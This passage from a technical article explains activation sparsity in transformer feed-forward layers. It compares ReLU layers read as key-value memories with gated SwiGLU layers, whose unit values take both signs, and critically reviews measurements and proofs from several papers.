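# Activation sparsity and signed activations in gated feed-forward layers

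## Feed-forward layers as memories, and the sparse ReLU case

Feed-forward layers contain most of a language model's parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A feed-forward layer maps its input to a longer inner vector, applies a simple non-linear function to it, and maps the result back to the original length. The coordinates of the inner vector are the layer's hidden units. A typical layer has several thousand, each with its own input weights and output vector.

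On any given token (a word or a piece of a word), some hidden units are zero and contribute nothing. Activation sparsity is the share of units that are zero, or close enough to zero that removing them would make little difference. The original 2017 transformer used an activation function called ReLU, which makes every hidden unit either zero or positive, and training tends to leave most of them at zero. This fits a popular view of the layer as a memory, in which a few stored patterns match the current text and each match releases a stored answer. Most language models of 2026 instead have a gated layer, usually SwiGLU, whose hidden units are almost never exactly zero and can be negative or positive. These layers therefore lack two properties that supported the memory view, the zeros and the constant sign. It helps to consider the two separately, because a method can restore one without the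 other.

### The residual stream and the two-matrix layer

A language model starts by turning each token into a vector of d numbers, its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream through one matrix multiplication and writes its result back through another. After the last layer, multiplying the stream by a final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which are the probabilities for the next token.

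Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates are not special. Hidden units are different because the activation function acts on each one separately, so rotating the hidden vector would change what the layer computes. That makes single units a natural place to look for meaning, though they may not have any.

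The original feed-forward layer has two matrices with one function between them. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Write kᵢ for the input weights of unit i and vᵢ for its output vector. Leaving out bias terms, the layer's output for an input x is

FF(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the input lines up with the unit's input weights. ReLU replaces negative dot products with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, called the unit value, multiplies the unit's output vector vᵢ, and the layer sums these products over all its units. For example, if a layer has three units with dot products of 2.0, −0.5 and −3.1, its output is 2.0 times v₁ because ReLU sets the other two unit values to zero.

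Written like this, the layer looks a good deal like a lookup table. A key-value memory stores pairs; it compares a query with all the keys and returns the values whose keys match. Earlier neural networks had a soft version of this, which scores every key against the query, passes the scores through a softmax, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

MN(x) = Σᵢ softmax(x · K)ᵢ vᵢ

where K stands for all the keys together. The two formulas differ only in the function in the middle. In the memory reading of the feed-forward layer, then, a unit's input weights are its key and its output vector is its value vector. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the observation to the inventors of the transformer themselves, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues built on it in 2019 by folding the feed-forward parameters into the attention layers as a fixed set of extra keys and values.

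A neural memory uses a softmax where the feed-forward layer uses ReLU. Softmax weights are all positive, so every memory slot contributes a little to every answer. ReLU activations are also never negative, but they can be exactly zero, so some slots contribute nothing. This makes the ReLU layer look more like a lookup table than a neural memory does.

### Looking inside the memories

On its own, the memory analogy is only a way of writing the feed-forward formula. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys match and what the value vectors contain. They did so partly because most research had focused on attention, even though feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters (8d² per layer, against 4d² for attention).

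They used a language model that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The model has 247 million parameters, ReLU activations, and 16 layers with 4,096 hidden units each, which makes 65,536 keys. They picked ten keys per layer at random, 160 in total. For each key, they computed the unit value at the end of every prefix of every sentence in the training set (a three-word sentence has three prefixes) and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then read these prefixes and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students marked each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

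Each of the 160 keys had at least one pattern, with 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one key in the first layer had its highest values on prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns dominated from layer 10 upwards. One key in layer 16 had top prefixes that were all about television programmes but had no words in common that would explain the pattern. In a second test, on 1,600 keys, Geva and colleagues deleted the first, the last or a random token from the top 50 prefixes and recomputed the unit value. Deleting the last token reduced the value most, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers, which fits the shift from shallow to semantic patterns.

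This is good evidence that a unit's strongest responses have something in common, but much weaker evidence about its ordinary responses. If a unit is on for a tenth of the tokens in a corpus of 100 million, which would not be unusual in this model, it is on about ten million times, and the annotators saw 25 of those. A "pattern" can also cover more than one idea. For one key in layer 5, nearly all the top prefixes ended in the word "press", but some were about pressing a button in a video game and others about journalists. The requirement of three matching prefixes is based on an argument that random sentences would seldom share a pattern three times in 25, not on a comparison with random directions in place of keys. *MemoryLLM* (2026) also criticizes this whole line of work because the inputs to the keys are residual-stream vectors that already mix in the context, so researchers have to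 mine large amounts of text afterwards to guess what a key responds to.

Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output embedding matrix and applied a softmax, as if that vector alone were the model's final state. They could do this because a feed-forward output is added to the same stream that the model finally compares with its vocabulary. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary. They then took the prefix that most strongly activated the unit's key and checked whether the token that actually came next was the value vector's top-ranked token. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens.

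A rate of 3.5% is thousands of times better than chance, but it means that even in the best layer, more than 96% of units lack this kind of match. The results are stronger for value vectors that put high probability on a single token. Of the 100 with the highest such probability, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and for 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes continued with the predicted token. The best cases look just like a memory. For example, one unit in layer 15 has a value vector that predicts "part", and 92% of its key's top prefixes continue with "part". The method may be unsuitable for the lower layers because it assumes that all layers use the same embedding space as the output, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive.

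One step in this argument depends on ReLU. A unit's output is its value vector multiplied by the unit value, which changes from token to token. Geva and colleagues note that this scaling does not affect the ranking of tokens, so one can read the ranking from the value vector alone. This is true as long as the unit value is positive. Multiplying a vector by 0.3 or 30 preserves the order of the tokens, but multiplying it by −1 reverses it. A ReLU unit's value is never negative, so each value vector gives only one ranking. The unit may still push some tokens down, since a value vector can have a negative dot product with a token's embedding, but it always pushes the same tokens down.

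Even in this model, many memories were usually active at once. On 4,000 validation prefixes, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 units (roughly 400 to 2,000) were active, depending on the layer, with fewer towards layer 10. Geva and colleagues compared the top token of the whole layer's output with the top token of every value vector in that layer, and found no match in at least 68% of cases. Where some unit did match, the token was often a common word such as "the" or "of" (60%) or the prefix had fewer than five tokens (43%). They suggest that individual units may cache very common patterns, while the layer handles everything else by combining units.

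Mixing also happens between layers. A feed-forward layer usually left the residual stream's top token unchanged. When the top token did change, it seldom became the layer's own top token; more often, the sum of the two vectors favoured a third token that neither had ranked first. Geva and colleagues conjecture that the layer works partly as a veto, lowering the current top token so that another can move up. So the paper that popularised the memory picture also shows its limits, even for the ReLU model, where the picture has the most support. A unit in that model at best contributes to an answer. The name is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum over units.

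### How sparse ReLU layers are, and why

Having up to half the units active is hardly sparse. Li, You and colleagues (2022) at Google Research counted zero activations across many models and reported much greater sparsity in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. They worked mainly with T5, a language model that processes input text with one stack of layers (the encoder) and generates output with another (the decoder), and with the Vision Transformer (ViT), which classifies images. In the Base size of both, a feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units. On average, only 3.0% of them were nonzero in T5 and 6.3% in ViT.

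In a freshly initialised T5, about half the units are active, as expected when random weights give positive and negative dot products equally often. By the end of training, the average share of active units across all layers had fallen to 2.7%, or about 83 of 3,072, with 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. This happened even though the training objective contained no penalty for active units.

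In a trained T5, different tokens use different units, as a memory would need, rather than all using the same few while the rest stay dead. Li and colleagues ran 800 text samples, about 410,000 tokens, through the model and counted how often each unit in the first encoder layer was on. A few units were on for about half the tokens, about 93.5% were on for less than a tenth, and none was dead. The other layers showed much the same pattern.

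Larger models were sparser, in that a smaller percentage of their units were on. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their units on. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage, but it raised the number of units on per token. That number is what matters for anyone hoping to explain a token by listing the units behind it, and wider layers make the list longer.

Neither paper isolates the cause of the gap between these figures and the 10% to 50% in Baevski and Auli's model. All the models are ReLU transformers, but they differ in architecture, training data and objective. It seems that ReLU allows a layer to be very sparse but does not by itself make it so.

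Li and colleagues found that training a ViT turns most units off even when structure is removed from the data. This suggests that sparsity isn't just a result of the network learning structure that lets it use few units for each input. When they replaced the labels in ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images, with random ones, fewer than 10% of the units were on in every layer of the trained network. The same was true when they replaced the images with random pixels. Finally, they generated an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the network never saw the same example twice and could not memorize the examples. The early layers became sparser than usual and the middle layers denser, with around 10% to 20% of units on, still far below the initial 50%.

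In that last control, a network trained on fresh noise has nothing to store or recognise, yet most of its units still become inactive. Sparsity alone is therefore not evidence that the active units match patterns, as the memory view holds. That evidence has to come from work such as the annotation of top prefixes.

Li and colleagues put the sparsity down to the way training begins, and they give a short theorem in support. Consider a network whose last two steps are a ReLU and a matrix of output vectors. Let pᵢ be the number that goes into the ReLU of unit i, let y be the target, and let the loss be half the squared distance between the output and y. For a unit that is on, so that pᵢ is positive, the derivative of the loss with respect to pᵢ is

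vᵢ · (Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ) vⱼ − y)

At initialisation the output vectors are random, with mean zero and no correlation with one another or with the target, so vᵢ · y and vᵢ · vⱼ, for every other unit j, average to zero. The only remaining term in the derivative is pᵢ times the average squared length of vᵢ, which is positive, so gradient descent pushes pᵢ down for every unit that is on. A random output vector adds noise to the answer, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to reduce that noise. ReLU has zero slope below zero, so once a unit is off for an input, nothing pushes it back up for that input. The same result holds for cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use.

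The theorem applies only to the first moment of training, because after one update the output vectors depend on the targets and the averages no longer cancel. Beyond that point, the argument relies on the observation that the share of active units kept falling for some time early in training and then settled at a low level. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) has since extended the proof from the end of the network to any intermediate layer, under weaker assumptions about the weights, and identifies a drift of the weights towards negative values as the direct cause of the zeros.

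Much of the interest in sparsity has been practical, because the computer can skip a unit's output vector in the second matrix when the unit's value is zero. Li and colleagues also trained models that keep only the k largest unit values in each layer and set the rest to zero. With k = 64 for T5 and k = 256 for ViT, these closely matched the ordinary models. The time saved was modest, around 10% for an 11-billion-parameter T5 with k of 128 or less, because current chips are built for dense arithmetic.

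### What the memory picture owes to ReLU

The view of feed-forward layers as memories relies on three properties of ReLU layers, which are easy to conflate because ReLU usually produces all three.

Few units are active on a given token, so anyone interpreting the layer has only a short list of contributors to examine. This sparsity is a matter of degree, and it comes from training, not from the ReLU formula, since about half the units are active at initialisation.

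With ReLU, every active unit has a positive activation, so it always adds its value vector to the output and can be interpreted from that vector alone. If activations could also be negative, a unit could add the vector on one token and subtract it on the next, and a reader couldn't tell which from the vector itself.

A ReLU unit is off when its output is exactly zero, so we can say that it took no part without choosing a threshold. The standard ViT uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and hardly ever returns exactly zero. Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so that they could count zeros. The change lowered accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58%.

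In a layer with no exact zeros, "sparsity" can mean two things. Exact sparsity is the share of unit values that are zero, and effective sparsity is the share that could be set to zero at a stated loss of performance. A GELU layer can have almost no exact sparsity but high effective sparsity, and neither measure depends on the sign of the values. Squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output and is usually used without a gate, keeps ReLU's exact zeros and produces no negative values. In gated layers, activations can be sparse and still take both signs.

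### Gated layers

In a gated layer, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights. The dot product of the input with the first set is the gate input, g, and the dot product with the second is the up value, u. The unit's value, h, is the activation function applied to g, multiplied by u. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) for convolutional language models, using the sigmoid, an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, as the activation. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used the GLU in the feed-forward layers of a transformer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid.

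The trial used the base T5 design, with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. A gated layer has three matrices and an ordinary layer has two, so Shazeer reduced the gated layer's hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal. Each model trained for 524,288 steps to fill in missing stretches of text. The score is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. In the formulas, Φ(g) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below g, and the rows without u are ordinary layers.

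| Layer | Unit value h | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, g) | 1.677 |
| GELU | g · Φ(g) | 1.679 |
| SiLU (Swish) | g · sigmoid(g) | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid(g) · u | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | g · u | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g) · u | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g) · u | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(g) · u | 1.633 |

SwiGLU's log-perplexity is 0.041 lower than ReLU's, so its perplexity is about 4% lower. The gain is modest but requires no extra parameters or computation. In shorter runs, which Shazeer repeated four times for each design, the scores varied by 0.01 or less, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Scores after fine-tuning were noisier. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average rose from 72.76 with ReLU to 74.56 with SwiGLU, but ReGLU scored highest on the older GLUE set.

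In the table, the smooth functions without a gate did no better than ReLU, and SiLU did slightly worse. Every version improved with a gate, even the bilinear one, which has no activation function, so the gain comes from multiplying by u. ReGLU, which still has ReLU on its gate and so still produces exact zeros, achieved 0.032 of SwiGLU's 0.041 gain, so in this experiment, at least, keeping the zeros would have sacrificed little.

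*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found the same order in another set of T5-style models with 223 million parameters. The final loss was 1.865 for the standard ReLU version, 1.832 for ReGLU and 1.807 for GEGLU, while GELU and SiLU without a gate again made almost no difference. The advantage looked smaller at a larger scale. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared models of 1.3 billion parameters on 27 tasks, and the average score was 42.95 with SwiGLU and 42.79 with GELU. They kept GELU for their large model, BLOOM, because SwiGLU had seemed slow, but then traced the slowness to an awkward layer width and recommended SwiGLU to others.

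The gate complicates the memory picture in two ways. A unit's key is no longer one vector, because the gate weights and up weights both affect how strongly the unit responds, and they may respond to different things. The unit value can also be negative, because u passes through no activation function. For example, a ReGLU unit with g = 2 and u = −1.5 has a unit value of −3, so the layer subtracts three times its value vector, which reverses the ranking of tokens one would read from that vector. ReGLU therefore keeps the clear distinction between active and inactive units, but its unit values no longer share one sign. SwiGLU has neither property, since SiLU is slightly negative for negative g and reaches zero only at g = 0.

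Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and attributed them "to divine benevolence". As of 2026, SwiGLU is the most widely used gated layer in language models, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, find that gating makes training converge faster but has little effect on the gap between training and test performance. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, explains the gains by the product of g and u, which lets a unit fit curves with quadratic pieces, while a ReLU unit has only straight ones. Both papers use a ReLU gate in their main derivations, so they explain why the multiplication helps but not whether the gate has to be smooth.

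## A single SwiGLU unit: signs, sizes and measured distributions

A SwiGLU unit multiplies two numbers, the activated gate input SiLU(g) and the up value u, and either one can be negative. The table shows five cases. The last column gives the value of a ReGLU unit, which uses ReLU on its gate, for the same inputs.

| g | u | SiLU(g) | SwiGLU value h | ReGLU value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | 6 |
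| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | −6 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | 0 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.015 | −0.03 | 0 |

When g = 3, the gate's output is positive, so the sign of u determines whether the layer adds or subtracts the unit's value vector. When g = −1, a ReLU gate would output zero, but a SiLU gate outputs a small negative value. In the fourth row, the input points away from both the gate weights and the up weights, so it matches neither half of the key, yet the unit still adds a positive multiple of its value vector. This fits poorly with the memory reading, because a lookup table has no equivalent operation.

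When g is negative, the size of h is never more than 0.28 times the size of u, because SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 near g = −1.28 and rises back towards zero as g becomes more negative. But nothing limits u, so h can still be large. A unit with g = −1.28 and u = −20 has a value of about 5.6, almost as large as in the first row. We therefore can't tell from the gate input alone whether a SwiGLU unit is active.

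Exact zeros almost never occur. Apart from rounding, h is zero only if g or u is exactly zero, which is rare because each is a sum of thousands of products. SiLU(g) rounds to zero when g is so negative that the result's magnitude is too small for the number format. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, this happens when g is below about −20.

### What follows from the formula

Suppose that for any given g, the up value u is symmetric around zero, so that u = 2 is as likely as u = −2. At a fixed g, h is the constant SiLU(g) times u, so it is negative half the time. This holds at every g except zero, so half of all unit values are negative, however often the gate is open. A unit whose gate is closed on 95% of tokens is sparsely active, but on the other 5% it still subtracts its value vector as often as it adds it.

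The sigmoid can also be written with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. This gives SiLU(g) = (g/2)(1 + tanh(g/2)), and so

h = gu/2 + (gu/2) · tanh(g/2)

The first term is half the product of the gate input g and the up value u, with no activation function. For large positive g, the two terms are nearly equal and add up to gu. For large negative g, they cancel, which closes the gate. Near g = 0, the second term is tiny, so the unit behaves like the bilinear layer in Shazeer's comparison. Reversing the input from x to −x flips the signs of both g and u, so the first term stays the same. Only the second term makes the unit respond more strongly to one input than to its opposite. By contrast, a ReLU unit that responds to x always gives zero for −x.

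The gate weights and the up weights might also be parallel, in which case u = cg for some constant c and

h = c · g² · sigmoid(g)

Neither g² nor the sigmoid is ever negative, so h always has the sign of c. With c = 1, h is 8.6 at g = 3 and 35.9 at g = 6, roughly the fourfold increase expected from a square. For negative g, h reaches a peak of only 0.48, near g = −2.2. The unit is therefore close to a smoothed squared ReLU. It recovers the constant sign that the memory reading relies on, but not the exact zeros.

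### Evidence that the two sets of weights align

Evidence for such alignment comes from *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, in which Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design in FP8, an 8-bit number format with a narrow range. Training went normally for about 200 billion tokens, then the loss rose sharply. When they kept the unit values in a 16-bit format and left everything else in FP8, the model trained successfully, so the problem was in the unit values.

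In one of the units that produced extreme values, the gate and up weights were almost uncorrelated after 8 billion training tokens. Their correlation rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while both weight vectors grew longer, and it was high at 330 billion. In another unit, the two vectors came to point in opposite directions, so c is negative and the unit's value is never positive.

Doubling the length of an input doubles both g and u, so any unit with an open gate roughly quadruples its value, even without alignment. Alignment means that the same inputs make both factors large, but for an input of a given length, the largest possible product gu is only twice as large with parallel weights as with perpendicular ones of the same lengths. Growth in the weights probably accounts for a good part of the extreme values.

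Fishman and colleagues also give a theorem, which says that training with weight decay (a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero) must end in alignment if the unit's gate inputs are large enough. At a point where training has settled, the pull of the loss on each weight vector balances the pull of the decay. If the gate inputs are so far from zero that the sigmoid is flat on every training example, the two balance conditions simplify to

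w_up = A · w_gate and w_gate = A · w_up

where A is a symmetric matrix that depends on the training inputs and the loss. Fishman and colleagues conclude that w_up must equal w_gate or −w_gate.

That last step does not follow in general. For example, if A is the two-dimensional matrix that keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, then w_gate = (1, 1) and w_up = (1, −1) satisfy both equations but are perpendicular. The conclusion also requires that A not have both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues. The equations do guarantee that the two vectors have the same length. Under the theorem, then, alignment is a possible result of training but not a certain one, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

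The measurements cover only units selected because they produced outliers, so they are weak evidence about the typical unit. The problem may not be specific to SwiGLU. The derivation uses no property particular to SiLU, and *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites later work which found that gated units in general, and the normalization steps before each layer, amplify outliers.

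### Measured distributions

Several groups have plotted the values inside trained gated layers, mostly because they wanted to save time by skipping the small ones. In *CATS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran 500 samples of web text through Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and drew histograms for an early, a middle and a late layer of each. The values cluster around zero, and about 70% have an absolute value below 0.15. The caption describes them as activations after the feed-forward layer, but they are presumably gate outputs, SiLU(g), because the method applies its cutoff there.

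SiLU(g) is within 0.15 of zero in two ranges of g. Below about −2.9, the sigmoid factor is close to zero, so the gate is nearly closed. Between about −0.37 and 0.27, the gate is about half open, but g itself is small. Between those ranges, the gate output is negative and its magnitude is above the cutoff, although a ReLU gate would give zero there. The peak at zero therefore includes both nearly closed and half-open gates. The histograms also show absolute values, which hides the sign, and they leave out u, so they don't show how large the unit values are.

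*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the TEAL method, plots the unit values in blocks 8, 16 and 24 of Llama 3 8B on C4, a large collection of web text. In each block, the vector that enters the feed-forward layer is roughly normally distributed. The unit values also have one peak at zero and an average of about zero, but their shape is closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pair of shapes in Qwen3-8B in the *Prox* paper. In both papers, the evidence for the Laplace shape is fitted curves drawn over the histograms.

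The TEAL paper does not try to explain these shapes, but it notes that multiplying a normally distributed vector by an independent, normally distributed matrix gives a distribution of the Laplace family. It also acknowledges that real weights and activations are not independent. Unit values may have a more direct explanation. Each is a product, which is small whenever either factor is small and very large only when both are large. The product of two independent, normally distributed variables already has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. A layer could therefore show this shape before it has learned anything, much as the ViTs that Li and colleagues trained on random data became sparse without any patterns to match.

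The symmetric histograms pool many units, so they cannot prove that individual SwiGLU units switch sign from token to token. The sign of any one unit is partly a matter of convention. Multiplying a unit's up weights and its value vector by −1 flips the sign of all the unit's values but leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Random initialization is equally likely to produce either version, and gradient descent then changes both in the same way. Over thousands of units, each distribution is therefore about as likely as its mirror image, and the pooled histogram would be nearly symmetric even if no unit ever changed sign.

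For reading units as memory slots, whether a unit switches sign matters more than the share of negative values. If a unit is always negative, one can flip its value vector and still read it on its own, but this doesn't work if the unit switches sign. Telling the two cases apart requires a count of signs for each unit, which neither paper gives.

### How much of the activity a few units carry

If the unit values did follow an ideal Laplace distribution, there would be a simple formula for how concentrated they are. The largest fraction f of the values would hold a share of

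(f/2)(a² + 2a + 2), with a = −ln f

of the total squared size, which is the sum of the squares of all the values. Liu and colleagues use it in *Prox* to calculate that the largest 30% of values hold about 88%. For a bell curve the figure is 78%, so the Laplace shape makes a difference, but not an enormous one. In the ReLU-based T5 that Li and colleagues measured, about 3% of units were nonzero and so carried everything. Under the Laplace formula the largest 3% carry only 32%. A SwiGLU layer with this distribution has some strong units and a great many middling ones, which is a much longer list of contributors than the memory picture suggests.

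Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) measured concentration directly in very small language models for *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, a study of whether a gate has to keep growing for large inputs, as SiLU does. They trained models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, three times each, and recorded the gate inputs and unit values on about a million tokens of held-out text. Gate inputs above 0.88 made up only 2.7% of the total in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger, but they accounted for 49% and 55% of the squared size of the unit values.

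Squaring exaggerates how much the few matching keys seem to contribute. If gate inputs followed a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same 2.7% and 5.0% of them above 0.88, the inputs above that cutoff would account for about 29% and 44% of the squared size of the gate outputs. The measured shares were only moderately higher, at 34% and 51%. The shares for unit values are higher still because u also tends to be larger when the gate is open. The reported figures imply that the average square of u, weighted by the squared gate output, was about 1.9 times as large above the cutoff as below it in the smaller model, and 1.2 times in the larger. The gate input and the up value are therefore not independent, at least in size.

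To see whether the models relied on the strongly open gates, Ge and colleagues altered the trained models in three ways, all affecting only gate inputs above 0.88. They capped the gate output at 0.62, which is its value at that point; they made it fade smoothly towards zero; or they set it to zero outright. They did not retrain the models afterwards. Their results, converted here from log-loss, correspond to these increases in perplexity:

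| Change to gate outputs where g > 0.88 | 9M model | 30M model |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at 0.62 | 3% | 13% |
| Faded towards zero | 10% | 35% |
| Set to zero | 50% | 161% |

Setting the gates with the largest inputs to zero does severe damage for a change that affects at most one gate in twenty. Capping them does far less damage. In a capped unit the gate is still open, and u still decides the sign and much of the size, but the output no longer reflects how strongly the gate responded. In these models, most of the useful information in a large gate input seems to be that it is large. This gives some support to the memory reading, in which a key either matches or doesn't. The experiment did not test the reverse case, setting the other 95% of gates to zero to see how much the remaining 5% can do alone.

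Ge and colleagues also trained models from scratch with MemGLU, whose gate is a constant times tanh(g)/cosh(g). This gate peaks at g = 0.88 and then falls back towards zero, so it closes again when the gate input is very large. The models ended within about 0.1% of the loss of their SwiGLU counterparts, slightly better at 9 million parameters and slightly worse at 30 million. Gate inputs beyond the peak were still common (5.2% and 4.0%), but they now carried only 12% and 9% of the squared size. The reliance on wide-open gates therefore appears to result from training with SiLU rather than from a requirement of language modelling. Unlike SiLU, MemGLU opens as wide at −0.88 as at 0.88, with the opposite sign, so models of this size evidently did about as well with a gate that has no closed negative side.

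It is hard to say how far these results carry over to large models. The smaller model has 6 layers of 512 hidden units and was trained on 50 million tokens. Its perplexity was about 307, so it had barely learned the language. The larger one has 10 layers of 1,024 units, was trained on 500 million tokens and reached a perplexity of about 35. The share of strongly open gates was nearly twice as high in the larger model, and every intervention was more harmful. This may be a trend, but two models are too few to establish one. The cutoff of 0.88 comes from the peak of MemGLU and has no special meaning for SwiGLU.

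### Ways of measuring sparsity

Statements such as "this layer is 70% sparse" depend heavily on the method of counting. Take a made-up layer with ten hidden units, whose values on some token are

6, −3, 1.5, −0.6, 0.4, −0.2, 0.15, −0.1, −0.03, 0.02

| Rule for keeping units | Units kept | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every value that is not exactly zero | 10 | 0% |
| Keep values of size 0.25 or more | 5 | 50% |
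| Keep the largest until they hold 90% of the summed absolute size | 4 | 60% |
| Keep the 3 largest (top-k with k = 3) | 3 | 70% |
| Keep the largest until they hold 90% of the squared size | 2 | 80% |

The measured sparsity of the same ten values ranges from 0% to 80%, depending on the rule. Counting exact zeros suits ReLU layers but is useless for SwiGLU. The fixed threshold depends on scale. Doubling every value makes it keep seven units instead of five, but doesn't change the results of the other rules. Top-k doesn't really measure sparsity, because choosing k sets it. Squared size gives the highest sparsity because the largest value alone holds 75% of the squared total. Choosing squared over absolute size can halve the number of units counted as active. No rule in the table uses signs, so making the five negative values positive would leave every row unchanged.

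An advantage of a threshold over top-k is that it can keep more units for some tokens than for others. Liu and colleagues measured this variation with the *Prox* method, which applies a fixed threshold in each layer to estimated unit values. In a typical layer, tokens at the 10th percentile had 64% of their units below the threshold, and those at the 90th percentile had 81%. They also compared thresholds with top-k at equal average sparsity, using two Qwen3 models and four sparsity levels. Thresholds did better in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.8 points over a set of standard tasks. Some tokens apparently need more units than others, so a fixed number of memory slots per token would be a poor description.

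The size of a unit value is also an imperfect guide to the unit's effect. The layer adds h times the value vector, so a small h can have a large effect if the vector is long. Doubling a unit's up weights and halving its value vector would leave the layer's output unchanged but make the unit look twice as active. All the rules in the table have this weakness when used to compare units.

A more practical approach is to remove small values and measure the model's performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep just enough of the largest values by absolute size to make up a chosen share of the total absolute size, and set the rest to zero. They repeat this for many shares and define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy. Critical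 sparsity is therefore effective sparsity with the allowed accuracy loss set at 1%.

In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size and was generally higher for the unit values than for the layer's input or the gate output. It also depends on the test, so a model has no single critical sparsity. In LLaDA-8B, which has the architecture of Llama 3 8B but generates text by gradually filling in masked words, critical sparsity for the unit values was 51% on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and 83% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

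### Whether SwiGLU must be less sparse than ReLU

In *MOYU*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that SwiGLU cannot be sparser than ReLU. They start from the result of Li and colleagues that, early in training, gradient descent tends to shrink positive activations. For positive g, they compare the value of a SwiGLU unit, SiLU(g) · u, with the value of a ReLU unit, g. Because SiLU(g) is smaller than g, they infer that SiLU(g) · u is too. They argue that a smaller activation gets a weaker push towards zero, so ReLU ends up sparser.

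The inference ignores the factor u. For positive g, SiLU(g) · u is smaller than g only if u · sigmoid(g) is smaller than 1, which means that

u < 1 + e^(−g)

The inequality always holds when u is at most 1 and always fails when u is 2 or more. In between, it depends on g. At g = 3, it holds only if u is below 1.05, so it fails in the first row of the sign table, where the SwiGLU value is 5.72 and the ReLU value is 3. By the paper's reasoning, gradient descent should then push harder on the SwiGLU unit than on the ReLU unit. Ma and colleagues also state that the SwiGLU value is smaller than u. For positive u, this is true only when SiLU(g) is below 1, which means g must be below about 1.28.

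Negative values cause a different problem. Ma and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the weights have "no negative features", but SwiGLU layers produce many. With g = 3 and u = −2, the inequality holds because the SwiGLU value, −5.72, is less than the ReLU value, 3, even though the SwiGLU unit is more active in magnitude. With g = −1 and u = −2, the inequality fails, since the SwiGLU value is 0.54 and the ReLU value is 0.

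The gradient argument also applies to negative values. The average slope at initialization has the same sign as the unit's value, so gradient descent pushes both positive and negative values towards zero. But SwiGLU lacks the flat stretch that keeps a ReLU unit at zero once it gets there. A SwiGLU unit near zero almost always still has a slope, so later updates can move it away again.

This is a better reason than the inequality to expect fewer exact zeros from SwiGLU, although that already followed from the formula for h. Effective sparsity, however, depends on how unevenly a trained layer spreads its activity over its units and on how much the model's performance drops without the units that have small activations. Comparing SiLU(g) · u with g at a single point can't determine either.

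## Setting small values to zero in trained SwiGLU models

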